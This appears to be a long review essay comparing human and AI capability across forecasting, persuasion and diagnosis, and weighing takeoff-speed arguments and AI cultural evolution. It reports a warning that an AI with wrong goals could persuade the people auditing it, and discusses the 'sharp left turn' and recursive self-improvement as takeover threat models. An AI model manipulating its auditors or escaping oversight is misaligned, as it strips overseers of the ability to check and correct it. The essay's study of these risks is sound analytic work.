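Adding more AI models may not have the same effect. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Arena*, asked six leading models to predict every match of the 2026 football World Cup. The models agreed with each other far more often than they were right, so a majority vote added nothing. People could lose their advantage in the same way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature and data. A doctor who reads the AI's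 diagnosis before examining the patient is also more likely to repeat its mistakes.

How people use AI matters too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people did 16 to 24 percentage points better working with an AI than alone. The paper calls any such improvement "synergy", but this does not show that the teams beat the AI. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, which is better evidence that they contributed something. In a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice, they gained nothing when the AI was wrong. The models were GPT-4o and a small version of Llama, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

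### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI bots answer the same questions about the next few months. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

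| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in the two 2026 tournaments are small enough to be due to luck. Individual professionals still did well. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring, though only four did so in the summer.

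Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held so far, since AI has roughly matched a team of trained humans without outperforming it. The questions don't fit the prediction exactly because they also covered subjects such as business, sport and technology. According to Metaculus, typical spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver.

Metaculus did not test a separate team of professionals working with AI. But de Neufville (2026), who forecasts for a living and works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals in these tournaments did the same, AI alone has caught up with people who were using AI.

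A second comparison also found AI and people about equal. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. Teams of forecasters do better than individuals. The company also suspects that the AI systems rely on prediction markets, because an earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown.

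These are good reasons to distrust the ForecastBench comparison, but they apply less to the Metaculus tournaments, which collect new human forecasts and combine them into a team forecast. When Good Judgment replied, it could still cite Metaculus's professionals as far ahead of the bots, but the 2026 tournament results no longer support that claim.

AI forecasters may have matched people because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, or they may be about to overtake people. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) offers some support for a limit, because it found that none of four leading models forecast the matches more accurately than the betting market. But Wang and colleagues found that their six models usually backed the bookmaker's favourite, and forecasts that copy the market cannot show whether anyone could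 beat it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats forecasting as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. If AI levels off at forecasting near the best humans, people may be close to a real limit in other fields too, but if it keeps improving, the limit was only a human one. In July 2026 he expected a good indication of the outcome within a year.

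AI has made forecasts much cheaper and faster, even without forecasting better than people. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, and estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Someone who checks an AI's forecasts without making them more accurate removes much of this advantage.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British political issues by text with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more, although most of the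 effect faded within months.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI's advantage from speed counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters outside fields like chess.

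It does not refute their second prediction, because changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice. A further study came closer by giving people a £1 bonus and asking them to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, when discussing an earlier test with a £20 bonus, that such tests prove little because people often give to charity of their own accord.

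Nobody in these experiments tried to talk people into something harmful, so the prediction is still largely untested. But the results weaken the reasoning behind it, because AI should not have beaten elite debaters by more than half if trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion.

The experiments also had no group in which people used AI while persuading others. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent this. A debater who could paste in the AI's messages would presumably have been as persuasive as the AI, but would have contributed little beyond choosing which side to argue.

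### Diagnosis and freelance work

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, imitates a human institution. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as a virtual panel of physicians who approach a case in different ways. In a 2025 test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it correctly diagnosed 85%, compared with 20% for 21 doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, AI or colleagues' help. The test therefore deprived them of most of the culture that makes doctors good at their work. It also compared AI alone with doctors who had no AI, so it does not show whether a doctor could have improved on the AI's diagnoses.

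The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The index compares AI alone with professionals' finished work and does not include people working with AI. Professionals still did better work on most of the projects, so a client who could tell which ones to give to an AI would do better than one who gave it everything. If AI keeps improving, that choice will matter on fewer projects, though the client will still decide what to order.

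### Improving the result and deciding what it is for

The trials measure only what people add by improving a result, as a radiologist does by spotting a tumour that an AI missed. They leave out people who set goals, such as a health minister who decides to pay for more cancer screening instead of more hip replacements. The minister can make that decision without being able to read a scan.

Supersession is about who decides how the world develops, so the culture reply requires people to keep the minister's role. They must be able to set goals and make sure that AI pursues them, but they do not have to improve every result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect work to move in this direction, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying tasks for AI and controlling how it carries them out.

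But people who cannot improve a result may also be unable to judge it. If the minister asks an AI whether more screening will save lives, and nobody in the ministry can check the answer, the AI has largely made the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with the wrong goals could persuade the people meant to audit it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that requiring human approval of every AI decision usually becomes a formality or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits, which need less human attention. These can keep people in control, but only if institutions are willing to enforce them even when that slows the AI down.

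In the culture reply, people stay in charge because their tools make them at least as capable as any AI. Where AI does just as well without people, they have to rely on laws and ownership instead. Rules work in chess, where tournaments ban computer help and people still compete for the world title. The ban works because every player has to follow it. A bank that made its AI wait for human approval before each trade would lose business to banks that did not, unless regulators imposed the same rule on all of them.

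## What human evolution implies about the speed of AI takeoff

Regulators need time to write such a rule, and the speed of takeoff helps determine how much time they have. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in the history of animals, and human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yet humans have built nuclear power plants, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on what people do to their forests. If a small biological difference led to such a large difference in power, a small improvement in AI might do the same.

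In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander scales the seven million years to AI's much shorter history. They are 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s is about one year. On that scale, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and nothing suggests that evolution and AI research progress at matching speeds. The human case helps with forecasting only if whatever made humans so powerful could also happen to AI.

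### Better brains or shared knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, gave the best-known version of the argument. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he imagined two observers who had watched life evolve but never seen intelligence. One predicts that hominids with language will design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this absurd, because natural selection has always needed far longer, and adds that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genome and so should do 95% as well. The sceptic is wrong, even though all past experience supports their view. The story shows that a change can be sudden and unprecedented, but it gives no reason to think that AI will bring another such change.

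Yudkowsky suspected that one improvement in the human line had led to the next. Understanding other minds may have helped language to develop, and language made politics possible, which gave an advantage to people who could outwit their rivals. He admitted that we can't tell the order of events from fossils.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how a steady process can have a sudden effect. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Let *k* be the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If *k* is 0.9994, one split leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, splits before the chain dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing until someone stops it. Fermi's team reached 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggests similarly asking how many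 further improvements each improvement to a self-improving AI makes possible.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, instead attributes human success to culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that a person without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his account, our ancestors became somewhat better at watching others, copying their movements, controlling their own hands and making distinct sounds. Together, these modest changes took them past the threshold at which knowledge could accumulate, without any new brain architecture.

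The evidence favours Hanson's explanation. In Herrmann and colleagues' tests, toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks overall but were far better at copying. The dates also fit. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains about as large as ours lived as hunter-gatherers for 96% of the species' existence. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticise psychology and neuroscience for a "myth of the heroic brain", which credits innovation to exceptional individuals instead of the network of people and ideas around them.

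Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". A species that could barely accumulate knowledge gave way to one that could. An AI that accumulates knowledge faster than people do would be joining a process already under way, much as a second, wider bridge to an island changes life there much less than the first one did.

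But later changes were also very large. Hanson pointed out in his debate with Yudkowsky that growth rates rose about a hundredfold with farming, long after people had begun to accumulate knowledge. Even if nothing can repeat that first step, AI might bring another change on the scale of farming.

### Gradual progress and who shares in it

Hanson expects AI to advance gradually because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the few largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. In 2019 he also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast suggested, though largely through small improvements, as he expected. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes and only a small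 part to breakthroughs.

Hanson also expects the gains to be widely shared. Early humans could not pass on their better brains to chimpanzees because genes rarely cross between species, so the improvements spread only as humans spread. Among people, ideas spread through imitation and trade, which limits how far an inventor can get ahead, and Hanson sees no reason why AI would be different.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems might share improvements to their software, but a person could not install "an improved cortical algorithm". This is a serious problem for using Hanson's argument to defend the culture reply. If improvements spread easily among AI systems, one company's AI is less likely to dominate the others, but people could still end up in the position of the chimpanzees. People would share in the gains only as owners or users of AI.

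### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side of the debate in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. He predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Alexander, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

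Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, since no slightly worse species had half of human technology. Christiano answers that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees that were better at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Small changes might have made them much better at all three, but those changes did not spread because they would not have helped chimpanzees survive. AI developers want useful systems at every stage and will adopt such changes as soon as they find them.

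Boyd and Richerson found that good copying is nearly useless to the first animal that has it, which supports him on this point. By contrast, a company whose AI gets slightly better at learning from a technical manual can sell the improvement at once.

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the comparison in a 2021 exchange. In the reply that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky stresses how general human intelligence is, noting that brains that evolved to chip flint handaxes and outwit other people proved good enough for nuclear engineering. He grants that progress should look different when developers aim for generality, but sees no reason to be confident that it will be smooth.

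Smooth progress can also have abrupt effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 changes all of society. The AI improves at the same rate in both years, but it overtakes humans only in the second.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's answer into two claims and estimates the probability of each. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along (50%). The second is that developers will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable (30%). If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15%. Ngo nevertheless became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, because he considers the arguments speculative and thinks they cover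 few of the relevant factors.

He doubts the claim about evolution partly because culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, and each successful learner teaches one other person, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) people on average:

| Chance of copying correctly | People who hold the skill before it is lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
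| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising the reliability of copying from 90% to 95% doubles the time someone has to improve a skill. On this account, even steady selection for better copying would have produced a late surge. The surge might still be spread out, because some skills are harder to copy than others. A group might be able to retain knowledge of how to fish long before it can retain knowledge of how to build houses, so its total knowledge could grow more smoothly than in any single row of the table.

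Ngo objects that developers also overlook things. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. An idea that researchers find late may also have a larger effect, because they can apply it with far more computing power. Many more people are now looking for improvements, so another oversight lasting decades seems less likely. A shorter one seems more plausible. Epoch AI found that progress was faster after reasoning models arrived, which suggests that one idea can still make a visible difference.

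The Cultural Brain Hypothesis gives another reason to doubt Christiano's explanation. In that model, growth can speed up sharply even though selection rewards useful knowledge from the start. AI might likewise improve slowly until it learns well enough on its own to produce knowledge that other AI systems can use, and then improve much faster.

The comparison is weaker for language models because they passed the threshold of learning from others before they could do much else. A chimpanzee slightly better at learning from its group had almost nothing to learn, whereas the first large language models had much of the internet to learn from.

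### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023) is the fullest argument against comparing AI development to human origins. A sharp left turn is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods for keeping it aligned with human aims stop working. People who expect one often cite the sudden rise of humans. Pope argues that this rise had a specific cause that AI development does not share.

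In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and has to learn it all again. Humans began to teach and copy one another, so each generation could start with some of what the last one knew.

Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The inputs are guesses, and an adjustment to a brain is not equivalent to an adjustment to a genome. But the conclusion does not depend on precise figures, because culture would still be more than 1,000 times as fast if only one part in a million survived.

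The gain was so large only because animals had been losing so much of what they learned. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They train each new model from scratch, but it uses much more computing than the last. If each model uses four times as much as the one before, reusing all the computing from every earlier model would add only about a third to the newest model's total (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Pope concludes that AI developers have already made the change that transformed human history, and that they have no comparable gain left to make.

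Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI could speed up AI research, or it could gather its own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave people time to experiment with it. He argues that forecasters should study these processes directly, because human evolution provides no evidence about them.

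### How little is known about the origin of culture

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the prize would spread a misleading account of evolution and replied with *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*.

Kulveit objects that animals have many ways of passing things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain, which suggests to Kulveit that monkeys can learn a lot by watching. If animals could already pass on so much of what they learn, Pope has to explain why they didn't make use of such a large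 benefit.

Pope's account can partly answer this objection. A young beaver inherits a dam but does not learn engineering from it. Mirror neurons do not guarantee good imitation either, since the chimpanzees in Herrmann and colleagues' tests copied only 10% of demonstrated solutions. Boyd and Richerson's finding about the first good copier also explains how such a benefit could go unused.

Another explanation, from Kulveit, is that ideas themselves began to evolve because people copied some more than others. This was a second evolutionary search running on human brains, much faster than the genetic one, and it soon led to things like fire, symbolic language and trade. In that case, the start of the new search was what mattered, and an increase in how much parents could pass on may have come later.

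He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by half. The string is about as long as 16 typed characters, so people would have been able to teach it to their children easily long before anyone found it. Fitness jumps when someone finds the string, even if memory and teaching improved gradually.

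Nobody knows whether the origin of culture was more like Pope's story or the spell. Pope's claim that forecasters can ignore human evolution depends on knowing what happened, so Kulveit's objection to it succeeds. But the objection doesn't show that AI will make a sudden jump. Kulveit thinks the uncertainty favours a sudden jump, if anything, but he also distrusts strong conclusions from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps.

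He also doubts that AI has already made the whole gain. In 2023, someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open another chat and find that the model had retained nothing. Genewein and colleagues still list learning continuously from experience among the abilities that researchers are trying to add. Whatever such a model works out in a conversation is lost at the end unless someone saves it, much as what one of Pope's animals learns is lost when it dies. Developers can save useful results and train the next model on them, so the loss is smaller than in animals, but they might still gain a lot by reducing it.

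### Three ways for AI to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is often described as an AI rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of it and compare each with a process in human history:

| Form | What improves | In human history | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | The design of the learner | Natural selection changed the brain | New algorithms, training methods and chips |
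| Memetic | The knowledge available to it | People accumulated books, tools and science | AI produces proofs, programs and data for later use |
| Cooperative | The division of labour | Farmers fed people who did other work | Specialised systems save resources and reinvest them |

AlphaZero shows how far memetic improvement can go with a fixed underlying design, since it became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games. Albert Einstein illustrates the role of cooperation. He had the benefit of earlier physics, but he could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to spend his days hunting or farming.

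Humans have relied on knowledge and cooperation because their genes change too slowly, but AI developers can also redesign the learner quickly. They can rewrite a training algorithm without waiting for a generation to grow up, and a better algorithm lets the next model learn more from the same data. When human knowledge outgrew what one brain could hold, people had to specialise. Developers can specialise their systems too, or build a system that holds more. This gives AI an advantage over the slowly evolving human brain that worried Hawking in 1996.

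An AI workforce can also grow faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Each of those researchers needs years of training. If AI could do the research, a company could run 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work. If the computing cost of each copy fell fourfold a year, the company could instead wait about two years and run that many copies for the same money.

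Adding more copies of an AI does not automatically make a better team. Genewein and colleagues think AI teams today gain mostly from working in parallel, because their members are usually the same general model with different instructions. They leave open whether real specialisation will become important. Experiments on groups of AI systems give some early evidence.

The speed of an AI takeoff depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose AI takes a year to double its research ability, then six months to double it again, then three months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical process can sustain this hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow it long before that point, although they do not know how soon.

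Some obstacles to a fast takeoff are physical, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. Developers also need a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, which becomes harder once it can do things they cannot check. Genewein and colleagues describe a third obstacle, the abstraction barrier, which is the closest to the culture reply. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts that people developed later, such as universal gravitation. If AI can only recombine the concepts it inherits, its progress still depends on human culture. If it can form new concepts but has to test them on the physical world, the speed of those experiments limits its progress.

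Such a barrier would still leave AI plenty to discover. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, an AI system that has discovered new mathematical constructions and faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). A computer can check these results without a laboratory, so they are weaker evidence about drug development, where a new idea may need years of trials.

### What the cultural explanation changes

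If culture made humans powerful, the argument from brain size is much weaker. People had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they had cities, so the human case gives little reason to expect that a somewhat larger AI model will suddenly dominate the world. Developers have enlarged their models many times, and they can measure the effect of each increase.

Explaining human success by culture also makes thresholds more plausible. On this account, modest improvements in copying and communication let knowledge build up without limit. An AI that could reliably keep what it learned at work and pass it to every other copy might bring a similar change, even if it did hardly better than earlier models on a test taken in a single sitting. Someone who accepts this account therefore has good reason to watch how AI systems store and share knowledge, as well as how clever each one is.

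Human origins provide almost no evidence about AI that improves its own design, because early humans could not redesign their brains. Direct measurements of AI research, such as METR's, are a better guide here than comparisons with chimpanzees.

Even a gradual takeoff could be too fast for people to keep up. Ngo notes that Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream forecast. If world output doubled every four years, it would grow by about 19% a year, compared with less than 3% now. Over 18 years, Hawking's figure for a human generation, the economy would become more than 20 times as large, even if growth never sped up further.

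## Whether AI systems accumulate a culture of their own

Moravec expected machines to carry on cultural evolution without people, and Levy saw no obstacle in principle to AIs building a cumulative culture. If they are right, culture gives people only a temporary advantage. But if people alone can build up knowledge over generations, AI will keep depending on them for much of what it knows, however capable each model becomes.

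AI systems can already reuse one another's proofs, programs and data, which Genewein and colleagues call memetic improvement. It is less clear whether a population of AI systems keeps improving on what it inherits, as people did with bows and kayaks.

### How people and machines pass on knowledge

Every new surgeon needs years of training, but a developer can copy a trained AI model as a file, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Training the original can take months and a great deal of computing, and each copy needs chips to run on.

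In Henrich's model, though, skills improve only because copies vary and a few turn out better than the original. If every copy is exact, the skill neither decays nor improves, however many copies exist. To improve, AI systems need some other source of variation, such as different experiences or the randomness in how language models generate text.

Copies of a model have different experiences once they start work, but someone has to save what they learn. One way is to write an agent skill, which *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes as a separate folder of instructions for a task, including which tools to use and what to avoid. An agent that works out how to get a refund from an airline's website can write down the steps, and thousands of other agents can follow them straight away. People write instructions too, but each reader needs time to study and practise them.

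Some systems write these instructions themselves. The system in *Memento-Skills* (2026) started with five skills and had 41 after practising on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. After practising on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it had 235. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a way for a group of working agents to pool their experience and revise the skills they share. However, the number of skills in a library is weak evidence of their quality.

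A skill file survives its author, unlike the Polar Inuit elders' knowledge of kayak building, but it can stop being useful. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that skill libraries become outdated as tasks, tools and models change. If the airline redesigns its website, every agent that relies on the old instructions may fail on the same day. Mistakes also spread as easily as improvements, because one agent's edit changes what all later agents read.

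### Agents that learn from earlier generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models could build up cooperation over ten generations. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units of a resource each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them chose how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. The pairings kept agents from repaying each other directly, so giving benefited an agent only if it earned that agent a good reputation. The six richest agents then survived into the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. If every agent always gave everything, they would finish with an average of 30,720 units, compared with 10 if none of them gave anything.

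In a second version, agents could also punish a partner by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's. The models behaved very differently:

| Model | Change in donations per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment | Effect of allowing punishment on final resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
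| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Without punishment, only Claude's average resources grew over the generations, and two of its five runs failed. Agents in the failed runs gave away 44% and 47% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of early generosity to avoid mutual distrust, but five runs are too few to show this.

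Claude's strategies also became more elaborate, though not always usefully. One from the tenth generation increases donations in the last 14% of rounds, even though the agents do not know how many rounds there will be. Children pick up the same kind of useless steps when they copy everything an adult does to open a puzzle box.

All three models are now old, and the experiment did not compare ten generations with one agent that had the same amount of practice. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, using much simpler AI systems that learned by trial and error. Their tasks were to memorise a sequence of digits, to reach a series of goals on a grid in the right order, and to find a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. Each new learner could watch the best member of the previous generation, but less and less often,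 until it had to act alone. On all three tasks, successive generations did better than a single learner with the same total experience.

This was partly because a single learner gets stuck in its early habits, while a new one starts without them. On the digit task, a single learner also improved when Cook and colleagues reset part of its network, though combining resets with new generations worked best. Death benefits human culture in a similar way, but AI developers can get this benefit and still keep the old model when they train a new one.

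Learners that trained with too accurate a demonstrator did worse on the digit task because they came to rely on the demonstrator and explored less, like the copiers in Rogers's model. In one version of the route task, most of the improvement came in the first two generations.

More recent models can invent a code and pass it on. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had two agents treat a series of sick aliens. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the remedies, but their messages could total only 150 characters per round. Between rounds they could discuss how to communicate better. Some pairs developed codes that outsiders could not read. In one, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left.

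After 14 rounds, a newcomer replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer could read messages from up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had defined their terms. Newcomers did better when they had read more rounds, and they often asked what a symbol meant. With a code that GPT-5.4 agents had invented, the new team succeeded in as many as 97% of rounds, compared with 85% for the original pair. With a code from Claude Opus 4.7, success fell from 94% to 55%. Llama 3.3, an older model that could not invent a code, partly learned one from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

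Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. Their experiment showed that a code can outlast one of its inventors and reach agents that could not have invented it. But each code was passed on only once, so the experiment does not show whether a tenth generation would have a better code than the first.

All these models had already learned human languages. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) studies populations of neural networks trained without any human language, and attributes the shared conventions they develop to cultural evolution.

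*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest to producing a culture that keeps growing. Its language-model agents lived in a simulated world, where they made artefacts, extended one another's, and set up institutions. This happened only when the agents faced pressure from their environment, had limited mental abilities and could share artefacts. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing.

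### Why large numbers of agents are not enough

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post, had more than two million registered agents by early 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that these agents hardly influenced each other and kept writing much as before, whatever response they got. No agent stayed influential for long, and the site developed no shared memory of who or what had mattered.

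In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used disguised accounts to post problems on Moltbook. Some were very difficult exam questions, some required agents to combine information from several posts, and some were as simple as counting in turn. On the exam questions, the site's agents together did worse than a single leading model. Most posts of the other two kinds received no reply. When agents did reply to a post that required combining information, they often combined it correctly.

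The agents were therefore more capable individually than as a society. Moltbook gave them no common task and no reward for building on each other's posts, and two million people in those conditions would not develop much of a culture either. The two studies are good evidence that having many agents is not enough to produce a collective brain, but they do not show that AI agents cannot form one.

Specialisation among AI agents is also often superficial. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) studied teams working on mathematics problems and removed the instructions that made one agent a planner and another an executor. Without roles, every agent gave its own final answer in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% with roles. The roles changed what the agents did but did not make the team's first answer more accurate.

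*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. Describing the model as an expert did not improve its work, and specialisation helped only when it came with a procedure to follow. Skill files can supply such procedures, so AI specialists may come to differ in what they know as well as in their assigned titles.

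### Large models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether AI has a culture of its own. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know, without any understanding of its own. A large model gives people a compressed and reorganised version of what other people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

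On this view, AI agents that exchange messages are recirculating human culture. Farrell and colleagues argue that imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated, and that large models lack people's ability to observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. They do not expect larger models to gain this ability, though they accept that some other kind of AI might. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to think that large models are developing into self-motivated agents.

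The John Templeton Foundation quotes Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, as saying that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, while large models are "terrible" at it.

Farrell and colleagues also explain why models should have this weakness. A large model learns to reproduce what is probable, so it should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in new ones. Mathematics is a good test of this because a proof of an open problem is new by definition, and a computer can check it.

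### What AI-found mathematics owes to people

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all of his checks and those of other mathematicians.

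The proof draws heavily on human work. It builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related problem that does not involve ordinary whole numbers. Stepanov's method relied on how many times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar approach. They looked for a substitute for Stepanov's repeated zeros in chains of theta lifts, a construction number theorists already used, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof also relies on many published theorems, which Rubinstein lists in a guide for human readers.

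Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. This is ordinary cumulative culture, like the improvement of Greenland's kayaks, but it took days instead of decades. But people took part in both versions, so this is a mixed culture rather than one that belongs to AI alone.

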